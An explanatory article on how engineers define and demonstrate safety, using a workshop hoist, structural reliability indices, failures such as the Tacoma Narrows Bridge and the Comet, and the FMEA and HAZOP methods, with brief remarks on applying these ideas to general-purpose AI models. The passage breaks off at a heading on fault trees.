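# How engineers define and demonstrate safety, and what that offers for AI systems with open-ended uses

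## What engineers mean when they call something safe

Engineers call something safe when the risk it poses in a particular use is low enough for people to accept. Safety engineering, the discipline that works out whether this is the case, developed around systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose failure can kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers call these systems safety-critical. The vocabulary varies between industries, so the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) compiled its *Risk Lexicon* to clarify what its own staff mean by words such as "risk", "hazard" and "harm".

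The nearest thing engineers have to a common vocabulary for safety is *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, a short guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC wrote it for committees that draft safety standards in any field. The 2014 edition is still current, though it has been under periodic review since October 2024.

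### A workshop hoist, and the words for what can go wrong

A hypothetical hoist in a small repair workshop lifts engines out of vans and sets them on a bench. Its casing holds an electric motor and a brake, and hangs from a roof beam on a single steel rod. A chain runs from the casing down to a hook, and a worker on the floor operates the hoist with a hand-held push-button control. A switch near the top of the chain's travel stops the hook before it hits the casing, and a plate on the side gives the maximum permitted load, 1,000 kg. The rod carries the full weight of the hoist and the engine, so if it breaks, both fall.

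ISO/IEC defines *harm* as injury to people or damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment, so a crushed foot and a smashed engine both count. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Here it is the heavy load in the air, which is present at every lift whether or not anything goes wrong. A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm, such as the rod breaking. Guide 51 uses *hazardous situation* for a circumstance in which somebody or something is exposed to a hazard, such as a worker standing where the engine would land. Engineers keep these terms separate because they can do something different about each, whereas in everyday speech people mix them up and call the broken rod "the hazard".

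*Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it is. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A thicker rod makes the event less likely. A railing round the lifting area reduces exposure but doesn't change how likely the rod is to break. A load that creeps down on a worn brake gives a worker time to step aside, while a load that falls when the rod breaks does not, so two equally probable events can carry different risks. A lower bench would reduce the severity by keeping the engine at knee height.

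The risk that remains after such measures is the *residual risk*. It never reaches zero, because ISO/IEC holds that every product includes some hazard. ISO/IEC ranks design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, because guards can fail, people can bypass them, and people may not follow instructions. For example, a sign reading "do not stand under the load" cannot replace a layout in which nobody needs to stand there.

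Guide 51 does not define terms for what a system should do or how it falls short, so engineers take these from other sources. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a paper by two specialists in the assurance of critical computer systems, distinguishes requirements from specifications. A *requirement* describes an effect the system should have on its surroundings, and a *specification* describes how the system will work to achieve it. For the hoist, one requirement is that the load must stay where it is if the electricity fails. The matching part of the specification calls for a brake that a spring clamps shut as soon as the current stops.

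A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, such as a hoist's load starting to sink while nobody is pressing a button. A *fault* is a defect that can cause a failure, such as a crack in the rod or a mistake in the controller's program, and it may be present for years before it does. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, describe two routes to failure. Either the system does not comply with its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. In the second case, a hoist built exactly to its drawings can still fail because the designer assumed lighter engines than it has to lift. (They use "specification" for a description of the system's function, which is closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby call a requirement. The word's meaning varies in this way throughout the literature.)

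### Reliability and security are different properties

Reliability is the probability that a thing performs its specified function for a given time under stated conditions. It differs from safety, though people often treat the two words as synonyms. Two versions of the hoist illustrate the difference.

Safety is different from reliability. Suppose the controller on a workshop hoist trips so often that the hoist fails to start on four mornings out of ten. The hoist is unreliable, but it is safe because the load stays on the ground when it fails. A second hoist has run reliably for ten years, with every part working as specified, but it is unsafe because it carries loads over a passage that staff use. Ten years without an injury would not show that it is safe, since ISO/IEC warn that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk.

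Leveson (2019), a safety engineer, draws scenarios that involve failures and unsafe scenarios as two overlapping areas, with plenty of each outside the overlap. In her example from the battery fires on the Boeing 787, the software satisfied all its requirements, but the requirements themselves were unsafe. Various electronics shut down, including the ventilation, and the crew could then not redirect the smoke out of the cabin.

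The first hoist's unreliability does no harm only because a hoist with nothing on the hook is safe when it stands still. An aircraft engine that stops in flight has no safe condition to fall back on, so reliability is a large part of its safety. Reliability and safety are still distinct properties, which is why Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's later paper with Carl Landwehr, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, lists them as separate attributes of dependability.

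Security differs from safety in the direction of the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby write that safety concerns the harmful impact a system may have on its environment, while security concerns the harmful impact of the environment on the system. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, likewise defines *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside". If the rod rusts through and the engine drops on a worker, the workshop has a safety problem. If a rival saws halfway through the rod at night, or takes over the hoist's remote control, the workshop has a security problem, which becomes a safety problem as soon as the hoist lifts a load.

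So the boundary between safety and security is not strict, and engineers disagree about how much it matters. In the draft third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, the IEC asks engineers to address malevolent action during hazard and risk analysis, but otherwise leaves it to separate security standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) and their security counterparts have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to join them. Another school counts any unacceptable loss as a safety matter, whatever its cause, because analysing accidents and sabotage separately duplicates effort. For example, a mechanical stop that keeps the hook from hitting the casing works equally well against a careless worker and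 a saboteur. But an attacker, unlike a rusting rod, may adapt to the inspection schedule, so a probability estimated from past breakages is little use for predicting sabotage.

### Safe for what, where, and at what risk

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk which is not tolerable, and *tolerable risk* as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. By these definitions, "this hoist is safe" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a use, an environment or an accepted level of risk. A complete claim might be that the hoist is safe for trained staff to lift loads of up to 1,000 kg straight up, in a dry workshop with nobody beneath the hook, if we accept a specified level of residual risk.

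A judgment that a hoist is safe no longer holds if any of these conditions changes. On a quay, salt air will corrode the rod, and in a school, children will pull the chain. The accepted level of risk also changes, because ISO/IEC call for a review whenever new technology or knowledge makes an improvement economically feasible. A hoist that everyone accepted as safe in 1960 may be unacceptable now, even if the hoist itself is unchanged.

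The dependence on environment is clearest in software, which does no physical damage until somebody connects it to something. The Ariane 4 rocket's navigation software worked well in that rocket but caused an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Regulators take this dependence into account. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function of a specific aeroplane.

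The public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. ISO/IEC call this a misunderstanding and would rather drop the adjective where it adds nothing, using "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". They say "safe" means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. This does not quite match their formal definition, because an unrecognized hazard can still carry an intolerable risk. But it describes what an engineer can honestly vouch for, since a claim of safety can be no better than the search for hazards behind it.

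Two more definitions establish how much of the user's behaviour the maker is responsible for. *Intended use* is use in accordance with the information that comes with the product or, where there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, and ISO/IEC include here the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Lifting a 900 kg engine is the hoist's intended use. Dragging a pallet sideways across the floor with the chain and hoisting a colleague up to change a light bulb are both misuse, but anyone who has worked in a workshop could predict them. ISO/IEC say designers should take predictable behaviour into account, even if the supplier thinks the customer is to blame.

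### The order of the work

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, for example by hanging a 1,000 kg test weight on the hook. *Validation* means checking that a system meeting those requirements serves its intended use in the real environment. For example, watching the workshop's staff lift real engines might show that they cannot see the hook from where they have to stand to use the control.

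Both are part of what engineers call the *safety life cycle*. The IEC 61508 definition, reproduced in the US Particle Accelerator School course *Controlling Risks* (2012), covers all the necessary activities from a project's concept phase until the safety systems are no longer available for use. The second edition of the standard is in force, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third in early 2027. The stages below follow the simplified list in Intertek's *Understanding the IEC 61508 Lifecycle* (2026), with verification added where Bloomfield and Rushby place it.

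| Stage | What engineers do | On the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and scope | Describe the system, its use and its surroundings | An engine lift for a dry workshop, up to 1,000 kg |
| Hazard and risk analysis | Look for ways it could do harm and estimate the risk | The load falls on a worker; the hook runs into the casing |
| Safety requirements | State what must not happen | The load stays up when the electricity fails |
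| Allocation and planning | Assign each requirement to a part, and plan the upkeep | The brake holds the load; the switch stops the hook |
| Design, building and verification | Specify the parts, make them, check them against the requirements | Choose the steel for the rod; hang the test weight |
| Installation and commissioning | Put the system in place and make it ready for service | Fix the rod to the beam and set the switch |
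| Validation | Check that it serves its purpose where it stands | Staff lift real engines |
| Operation, maintenance and modification | Inspect, repair, and reassess before any change | Examine the rod for cracks; repeat the analysis before fitting a larger motor |
| Decommissioning | Take the system out of use without causing harm | Lower the casing and scrap the rod so that nobody reuses it |

The process is less orderly in practice than in the table. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a loop in which a fix for one hazard introduces new ones. For example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay must then ask what happens if that system fails. They repeat the analysis until they find no new hazards.

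Mistakes near the top of the table cause the most incidents. *Out of control* (2003), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade-press summary, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The sample is small and the analysis is unchanged from 1995, though HSE maintains that the findings still apply. Bloomfield and Rushby report a stronger pattern in aviation, where they attribute all such failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards and know of no accident to a modern aircraft that came from a failure of verification. They cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose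 design did not deal with the consequences of a fault in one sensor.

All of this work starts with the first row of the table, where somebody writes down what the system is for and where it will be used. For the hoist, that takes an afternoon. Developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and go into many kinds of product, cannot do the same. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that these developers will find it hard to carry out the early steps, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements, because the eventual applications and their environments may be unknown. They assign those steps to the people who build the applications. Some critics go further and argue that no condition would count as a failure of such a model. The IEC's 2025 draft of the vocabulary for IEC 61508 includes definitions concerning artificial intelligence, but defining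 the technology does not specify what a system will be used for. That leaves open how hazard, requirement, validation and tolerable risk apply when nobody has fixed the system's purpose.

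## Failure under load: limits, margins and the probability of collapse

A failure criterion is a condition, stated in advance, that counts as failure if anyone observes it. Structural engineers write unusually exact ones because much of their work consists of comparing the force on a part with the force it can carry. The steel rod that holds up the workshop hoist is one of the simplest cases.

### Stress, yield and fracture

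When the hoist holds a 1,000 kg engine still, the engine and the casing (say 200 kg) pull on the rod with about 12 kilonewtons (kN). One kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg. The pull rises sharply if the worker takes up a slack chain too fast and jerks the engine off the floor. Suppose the hardest pull in a hoist's working life averages 30 kN, and some workshops treat their hoists more roughly than others.

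Whether 30 kN is a lot depends on the thickness of the rod. Engineers therefore divide the force by the area of the cross-section that carries it, and call the result *stress*. This rod is 16 mm thick, so its cross-section is about 200 square millimetres and the stress is 150 newtons per square millimetre. Designers can then take the result of a laboratory test that pulls apart a small sample of the same steel and apply it to a rod of any thickness.

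At low stress the sample stretches slightly and springs back when the machine releases it. Beyond a certain stress it *yields*, meaning it stays stretched. If the machine keeps pulling, the sample eventually breaks, which engineers call *fracture*. Ordinary structural steel yields at around 250 newtons per square millimetre and breaks at 400 or more, so the rod would yield at 50 kN and break at about 80 kN.

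The designer has to decide whether yield or fracture counts as failure. A rod that has yielded still holds the engine, but it is longer than it was, and nobody can confidently predict how it will behave at the next lift. EN 1990 is the standard on which the other European structural standards rest. CEN's *Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), the public draft of its latest edition, says designers may treat a state before collapse as the limit when the structure stretches a good deal before it breaks and the moment of collapse is hard to define. The hoist's designer does this and sets the rod's strength at 50 kN, the load at which it yields. The designer would not have this choice with a cast-iron rod, because cast iron hardly stretches before it breaks.

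### Two kinds of limit

CEN defines a *limit state* as the state beyond which a structure no longer meets the relevant design criteria. *Ultimate* limit states concern collapse and other structural failure, and so the safety of people. The obvious ones for the rod are breaking and stretching too far. CEN's list also includes buckling (a slender column folding sideways under a load too small to crush it), loss of balance, fatigue and vibration.

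*Serviceability* limit states concern whether the structure works normally, whether people find it comfortable and whether it looks sound. If the roof beam sags under an engine and jams the door below it, the beam has exceeded a serviceability limit, although nothing is close to collapse. CEN calls this limit reversible if the door opens again once the engine is down, and irreversible if the sagging has left lasting damage, such as cracked plaster.

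A designer needs several criteria for one beam, each with its own threshold, and the beam can meet some but not others. Under CEN's definition, not meeting any one of them is a failure, even if the only result is a jammed door. Engineers accept a much higher probability of a jammed door than of a falling beam.

### Safety factors and partial factors

The *safety factor* is strength divided by load. For the rod it is 50/30, or about 1.67. The surplus strength allows for the designer's small errors and for things the designer could not know, such as a weak batch of steel, an engine heavier than its label or a worker who handles the controls roughly.

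For a long time engineers chose the safety factor from experience, often experience of failure. According to a lecture for computer scientists published by USENIX, a computing association, one in four iron-truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s, and bridge builders came to design for three to six times the calculated load. A factor that large allows for many unknowns, but it takes a lot of iron and doesn't show whether the main uncertainty is about the load or the strength.

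Modern codes split the single factor into *partial factors*, which raise the load and lower the strength separately. The designer starts from cautious estimates called *characteristic values*. For strength, this is usually a value that only 5% of samples would fall below. For wind and snow, it is a level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any given year. The designer then multiplies each load by its factor, divides the strength by another, and checks that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

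*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) gives typical values. Permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, get a factor of 1.35, and variable loads, such as wind, snow and people, get 1.5. The strength factor is 1.0 for the yield strength of steel and 1.5 for the compressive strength of concrete, which varies more from batch to batch.

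Suppose tests on many rods like this one show an average strength of 50 kN with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 4 kN. If the strengths follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the rods lie within 4 kN of the average, and only 5% are weaker than 43.4 kN. The factor for steel is 1.0, so the strength used in the check is also 43.4 kN. If the designer takes 30 kN as the characteristic load and treats all of it as variable, the increased load is 45 kN. The rod narrowly fails the check, and the designer needs one with a cross-section about 4% larger.

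### Deriving the reliability index

Neither kind of factor measures how likely the rod is to fail. To estimate that, engineers treat both strength and load as uncertain. The margin M is the strength R minus the load S, and the rod fails if M is below zero.

Suppose that R and S each follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, and that they are independent, so that knowing how strong a rod is tells nobody anything about how hard its owner will pull on it. Then M is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the *sum* of the two variances, because an unusually weak rod and an unusually hard pull both eat into the margin. The *reliability index*, written β, is the number of standard deviations by which the average margin lies above zero:

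β = (mean R − mean S) / √(variance R + variance S)

The probability of failure is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its average.

The rod's mean strength is 50 kN with a standard deviation of 4 kN, and its mean load is 30 kN with a standard deviation of 3 kN. The mean margin is therefore 20 kN, with a standard deviation of √(16 + 9), or 5 kN. The index is 20/5, or 4, so the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000 over the hoist's working life.

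Now suppose that the supplier is less consistent and the workshops are less predictable, so that both standard deviations double, to 8 and 6 kN. The safety factor is still 1.67 because the averages have not changed, so an engineer who knew only the safety factor would see no difference between the two hoists. But the standard deviation of the margin is now 10 kN, the index drops to 2, and the probability of failure rises to about 2 in 100, some 700 times what it was.

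### The trouble with the tails

A probability of 3 in 100,000 depends on the far ends, or *tails*, of the two distributions, where the weakest rods and the hardest pulls lie. Nobody has data there, so engineers extrapolate from a bell curve. A supplier might test a few hundred rods, which is enough to estimate the average and the spread but not the shape of the tails. Other curves fit the middle of the data about as well and have much fatter tails.

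For example, Köhler and colleagues model extreme wind, snow and floor loads with the Gumbel distribution instead of the bell curve. The Gumbel distribution suits the largest of many values and has a longer upper tail. If the rod's load follows a Gumbel distribution with the same average and standard deviation as before, the probability of failure is about 15 times higher. Dropping the assumption that load and strength are independent has a similar effect. A workshop that overloads its hoist may well also let the rod rust, so the weakest rods would tend to carry the heaviest loads. The last row of the table assumes a moderate correlation of −0.5 between load and strength.

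| Assumption about the rod | Safety factor | Index | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent, deviations of 4 and 3 kN | 1.67 | 4.0 | 3 |
| The same, with both deviations doubled | 1.67 | 2.0 | 2,300 |
| Original deviations, load follows a Gumbel distribution | 1.67 | 3.3 | 47 |
| Original deviations, weaker rods carry heavier loads | 1.67 | 3.3 | 50 |

Another defect of the simple formula is that, for anything more complicated than R − S, the index depends on how the engineer writes the failure criterion. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026), a study of concrete design, gives the example of a rod that fails when R − S is below 0, which is the same event as R/S being below 1. Working from the ratio with the usual straight-line approximation gives an index of 3.1 instead of 4. Better methods avoid this by measuring the distance to the most likely point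 of failure, which is the same however the criterion is written. The choice of method still matters. In one of the study's calculations, a simplified method from the new European concrete standard gave an index of 4.29, or a failure probability of 1 in 110,000, while a simulation of the same case gave 3.57, or 1 in 5,600.

Engineers have partly dealt with this by convention. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Reliability* calls for calculations that use standardised types of distribution. Engineers who follow the convention will get comparable answers even if the tails of those distributions are wrong, so the reliability index is a good way to rank designs, though it is a poor forecast of how many will collapse.

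### The target in EN 1990

The current edition of EN 1990, published in Britain as BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), has its guidance on reliability in an annex that each country may choose whether to apply. The usual target for an ordinary building is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, which CEN gave in the 2020 draft and Köhler and colleagues treat as the prescribed target in their study of the final draft. Taken literally, this means a probability of failure of about 7 in 100,000 over those 50 years, which CEN rounds to 1 in 10,000. The target is 4.3, or roughly 1 in 100,000, where a collapse would have more serious consequences for people or the economy, and 3.3, or roughly 1 in 1,000, where the consequences would be minor.

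The equivalent target for a single year is higher, at 4.7, because a building is less likely to fail in one year than in 50. CEN's conversion assumes that failures in different years are independent and that nothing deteriorates. But a weak beam stays weak from year to year, so the failures are not entirely independent.

*Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) reports that design codes had no formal targets before 1970 and that the first generation of EN 1990 already used 3.8. The targets are based on several considerations, including the cost of extra safety, the risk to human life and the reliability that earlier codes had achieved. CEN lets the authorities calculate the index of a set of existing structures that everyone considers satisfactory and adopt the result as the target. The advantage of this method, which can sound circular, is that errors in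 the assumed tails partly cancel out if the new calculation makes the same assumptions as the old one. The method requires a large stock of similar structures that have stood for decades.

Some older targets also depended on how much warning a structure gives before it fails. Vrouwenvelder reproduces Scandinavian recommendations from 1978 in which the one-year target reliability index for a serious failure was 3.7 if the material would stretch first and 4.7 if it would break suddenly. Under those targets, the cast-iron rod would need a probability of failure nearly a hundred times lower than the steel rod's.

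Designs that follow the partial factors do not all meet the target. Köhler and colleagues checked 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. The average index was between 3.48 and 3.74, depending on which of three permitted formulas the designer used to combine the loads. With the formula whose average was closest to the target of 3.8, individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports average indices that generally exceed the target, but also a large scatter, with a non-negligible share of designs below it.

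Much of the scatter arises because one factor of 1.5 has to serve for every variable load. When Köhler and colleagues let the factors differ, the best values were 1.60 for loads such as people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, and the scatter fell by about half. The same bluntness explains why the hoist's rod failed its partial-factor check although its index of 4 is above 3.8. The load on the rod varies much less than snow does, so a factor that also has to cover snow is too cautious for it. (Strictly, EN 1990 would apply to the roof beam and not to the rod, which is part of a machine.)

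CEN also makes no allowance for gross human error, such as a designer misplacing a decimal point or a builder leaving out half the bolts. CEN warns in its draft that the calculated probabilities are therefore not directly related to observed failure rates, which human error strongly influences. Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that the Eurocodes have led to higher failure rates in roughly 20 years of use. That is reassuring about the rules as a whole, but it cannot confirm that any particular building has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse.

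### Breaking an airliner's wings

Aviation regulators use a much simpler criterion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the designer of a large US airliner multiplies the *limit load*, the highest load expected in service, by a safety factor of 1.5 to get the *ultimate load*. The rule that sets this factor, *Factor of safety*, has not changed since 1970 and was still in force in early 2026.

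*Subpart C—Structure* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets different criteria for the two loads. At limit load the structure must not suffer harmful permanent deformation, and at any load up to that point it must not deform in a way that interferes with safe operation. At ultimate load it may deform permanently, but it must hold for at least three seconds without failing. The three-second rule does not apply if the manufacturer proves the strength with a dynamic test that simulates real conditions. The limit-load requirements resemble a serviceability limit, and the ultimate-load requirement resembles an ultimate limit.

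A factor of 1.5 is low compared with the bridge builders' three to six, but an aircraft with a factor of six would be too heavy to be useful. Regulators can accept 1.5 partly because they know the loads well. *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (Sieker, 2012) cites the European version of the rules, which requires every large airliner to be designed for manoeuvres of up to 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. At 2.5 g, the wings must support 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, so with the factor of 1.5 the ultimate load corresponds to 3.75 times the weight. US rules also require manufacturers to validate their methods of calculating loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

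Boeing tested the wings of its 777 on 14 January 1995. Aviation Week reported that the test took two and a half hours and bent each wing by about 25 feet before both snapped under a load of 500,000 lb. They broke at 154% of limit load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. This is better than breaking at 200%, because a wing that strong would carry unnecessary metal on every flight.

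In February 2006, a wing on the Airbus A380 test aircraft, which had already withstood limit load, broke between the inner and outer engines at about 145% of that load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reports that the wing fell 3.3% short of the required load and bent more than 24 feet. Airbus expected to make "refinements" without redesigning the wing, and AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that Airbus officials conceded that "some slight improvements" might be necessary. Engineers from Airbus and from the European and American regulators were to review the break before the design could be certified. Airbus then reinforced the wing, adding about 30 kg, and both regulators certified the aircraft that December.

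An aircraft can pass even after its wing has broken early, because the test is only part of the evidence. Hoversten's *Under Stress* quotes Jenks, who led development of Boeing's 787, as saying that "the basis of [federal] certification is analysis supported by test". Engineers calculate how the whole structure will behave, and the test shows where those calculations are wrong. When they know where the wing broke and at what load, they can work out how much metal to add and where.

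The A380 test also shows the value of setting the criterion in advance. A wing that fails at 145% of the highest load it should ever meet is very strong by most everyday standards, and without the rule Airbus could reasonably have argued that it was strong enough. Because the rule was already in place, the result counted as a failure and Airbus had to change the wing.

### Tacoma Narrows: a load nobody had counted

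The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940, with a main span of 2,800 feet and an unusually narrow, shallow deck. It collapsed on 7 November that year in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger winds, but had treated wind as a steady sideways push. The board of engineers that investigated the collapse for the US government found that the bridge could safely resist all the steady forces, including wind, that designers of such bridges usually considered.

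The wind destroyed the bridge in a different way, by making the deck twist about its centre line, one edge rising as the other fell. The twisting changed the flow of air over the deck, which pushed the deck further round, so each swing drew more energy from the wind than the bridge could dissipate. Engineers call this *flutter*. A steady wind is enough to cause it, though popular accounts often suggest that gusts must match the bridge's natural rhythm. After about an hour of violent twisting, the hangers broke and the deck fell into the water.

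A larger safety factor against the sideways push would have done little to prevent this. The load that mattered depended on the bridge's own movement, so there was no fixed S to compare with R. The bridge needed a stiffer deck and a shape that let the air through. Its replacement, which opened in 1950, had both, and engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel first.

The deck had rippled up and down in light winds since before the opening, and drivers nicknamed the bridge "Galloping Gertie". People took the movement for an annoyance to drivers, which EN 1990 would class as a serviceability problem, but it was a warning of an ultimate limit state. CEN's draft now lists failure caused by vibration among the ultimate limit states that designers must check where relevant.

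### The Comet: a strong cabin that wore out

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, flew high enough to need a pressurised cabin. De Havilland designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times the normal pressure difference and tested a section of it to twice the normal difference. Both figures exceeded the requirements of the time. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up in the air over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people.

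The cause was *metal fatigue*. A load far too small to break a part can still open a tiny crack in it, usually at a corner or a hole where stress concentrates, and each repetition makes the crack a little longer. The Comet's cabin swelled slightly on every climb and shrank on every descent, so its strength fell with each flight although the load stayed the same. A safety factor the manufacturer had measured on a new cabin was no guide to the strength of the same cabin a thousand flights later.

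Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the fuselage apart as it would with compressed air. The skin tore from the corner of a window opening after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including 1,221 real flights made before the test. The two lost Comets had made about 1,290 and 900 flights.

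De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the accidents, and its test section of fuselage had survived about 18,000 pressurisations. But the company had earlier pumped the same section up to twice the normal pressure to prove its strength, and the investigators concluded that this had made it last longer. At double pressure, the metal at the corners of the windows stretched permanently. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched spots. Later pressurisations had to overcome that squeeze before they could pull a crack open, so cracks grew much more slowly than they would in an aircraft whose cabin had never been pressurised that far. The strength test had made the section unrepresentative of the aircraft that passengers flew in, which can happen whenever engineers use one specimen for several tests.

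Manufacturers now test static strength and fatigue separately. Besides breaking one 777, Boeing put another airframe through simulated flights from 1995 to 1997, using 100 hydraulic actuators to reproduce taxiing, manoeuvres, gusts and cabin pressure (Boeing, *777 Quality Information*). Fatigue can still surprise manufacturers, as it did with the A380, whose wing rib brackets developed cracks after the aircraft had entered service (The Conversation, *The Airbus A380 wing cracks*). The European regulator warned that the cracks could weaken the aircraft's structure if they were not found and repaired, while Airbus maintained that the ribs were not a main load-bearing structure and that the aircraft remained safe to fly.

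### What a load criterion needs

To predict that a structure will fail above a certain load, engineers must be able to measure the load in the same units as the strength. They can do this for the hoist's rod and the airliner's wing, because a test rig can apply a known force and a gauge can record the force in use. On the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, wind speed alone did not determine the load, which also depended on how the deck was moving.

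Engineers also need to know the range of loads the structure will meet. An airliner's limit load is credible because regulators prescribe the manoeuvres and manufacturers have decades of flight measurements. The index of 4 for the hoist's rod is valid only if workshops use the hoist to lift engines. If a workshop uses it to drag a van out of a ditch, that pull does not belong to the distribution with an average of 30 kN, so the calculated probability does not apply.

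The third requirement is a model of how the thing breaks. The Comet's designers got this model wrong. They could measure the cabin pressure and knew its range almost exactly, because the crew controlled it, but their model did not predict how quickly cracks would grow from the windows. CEN asks designers to consider every condition they can reasonably foresee. It also asks them to guard against what their model leaves out by making structures robust, so that an unforeseen event does not cause damage out of proportion to its cause.

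Strength and load are useful as a pair because comparing two numbers is enough to tell whether the rod will hold. AI developers set a similar kind of limit with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are required. For these thresholds to mean what a load limit means, developers need some equivalent of the gauge, the range and the model.

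## Hazard analysis: finding the ways a system can cause harm

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge checked it against every load they usually considered, but they left out the effect of wind that destroyed it. In *hazard analysis*, engineers look for such omissions by systematically examining a design for ways it could cause harm. They record what they find so that somebody can deal with each item before the system goes into use.

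Anyone can find some of a hoist's hazards by watching it, but people who search without a plan tend to find the hazards they have met before. In each method below, the analyst works through a fixed set of questions. The methods differ mainly in whether those questions start from the system's parts, its functions, an accident, or the commands that control it.

### Starting from the parts: FMEA

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) needs a list of the system's parts. For each part, the analyst writes down every way it can fail (its *failure modes*), how each failure would affect the rest of the system, and how anyone would notice it. A few lines from the hoist's worksheet might look like this.

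| Part | Failure mode | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | Breaks at a fatigue crack | Casing and engine fall | Inspection, if the crack has reached the surface |
| Brake | Spring weakens | Load creeps down | The worker sees it sink |
| Brake | Jams shut | Motor cannot lift | At once |
| Top limit switch | Contacts stick together | Hook can run into the casing | Nobody notices until the hook gets that high |
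| "Up" button | Sticks down | Hook keeps rising | At once, with little time to react |

The limit switch is the most useful entry because a hoist with a stuck limit switch works normally until someone needs the switch. The designer should therefore have workers test the switch at the start of each shift.

Many companies rank the lines by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three scores. The resulting ranking can be misleading. For example, a failure that kills somebody (10), happens rarely (2) and is easy to notice (2) scores 40, and so does one that scratches the paint (2), happens fairly often (5) and is harder to notice (4). Multiplying the scores has no clear meaning because they only show order, and a severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a severity of 5.

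FMEA covers failures of single parts thoroughly but handles combinations of failures poorly. The worksheet has a line for the stuck button and another for the stuck limit switch, but none for both being stuck at once. It also has no line for accidents that begin with every part working. For example, if a worker tries to lift an engine that is still bolted to its van, the motor may pull hard enough to break the rod.

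### Starting from the functions: HAZOP

The chemical company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) for its plants in the 1960s. The study starts from a description of what each section of the system should do. A team whose members know different aspects of the system, such as its designer, an electrician and a worker who will use it, applies a list of *guide words* to each function in turn. The team uses each guide word to identify a deviation from the intended function, then asks what could cause it, what would follow and what already protects against it.

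One function of the hoist is to raise the hook at a steady speed while the worker presses "up".

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hook does not rise | Power cut | The engine stays on the floor |
| More | Hook rises too fast | Wrong motor setting | The engine jerks off the floor and strains the rod |
| Reverse | Hook goes down | An electrician has swapped two supply wires | The top limit switch no longer protects anything |
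| Late | Hook stops late | Worn brake | The engine hits whatever is above it |

The "reverse" line shows how HAZOP can find a hazard that FMEA misses. Many workshop hoists have a three-phase motor, which turns the other way if an electrician swaps any two of its three supply wires. The worker soon notices that the buttons work backwards and may get used to it. But if the top limit switch interrupts only the "up" circuit, the motor is now raising the hook on the "down" circuit, so the switch opens as designed and the hook keeps rising into the casing. The FMEA worksheet has no line for this because no part has failed. A HAZOP team can find it by considering the word "reverse", provided that somebody on the team knows how the switch is wired.

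HAZOP can miss hazards in the intended function because it treats that function as correct. If the team has agreed that the hoist should carry engines across a passage that staff use, doing so doesn't count as a deviation. Teams also usually consider one deviation at a time, and studying a large plant can take them weeks.

### Starting from the accident: fault trees

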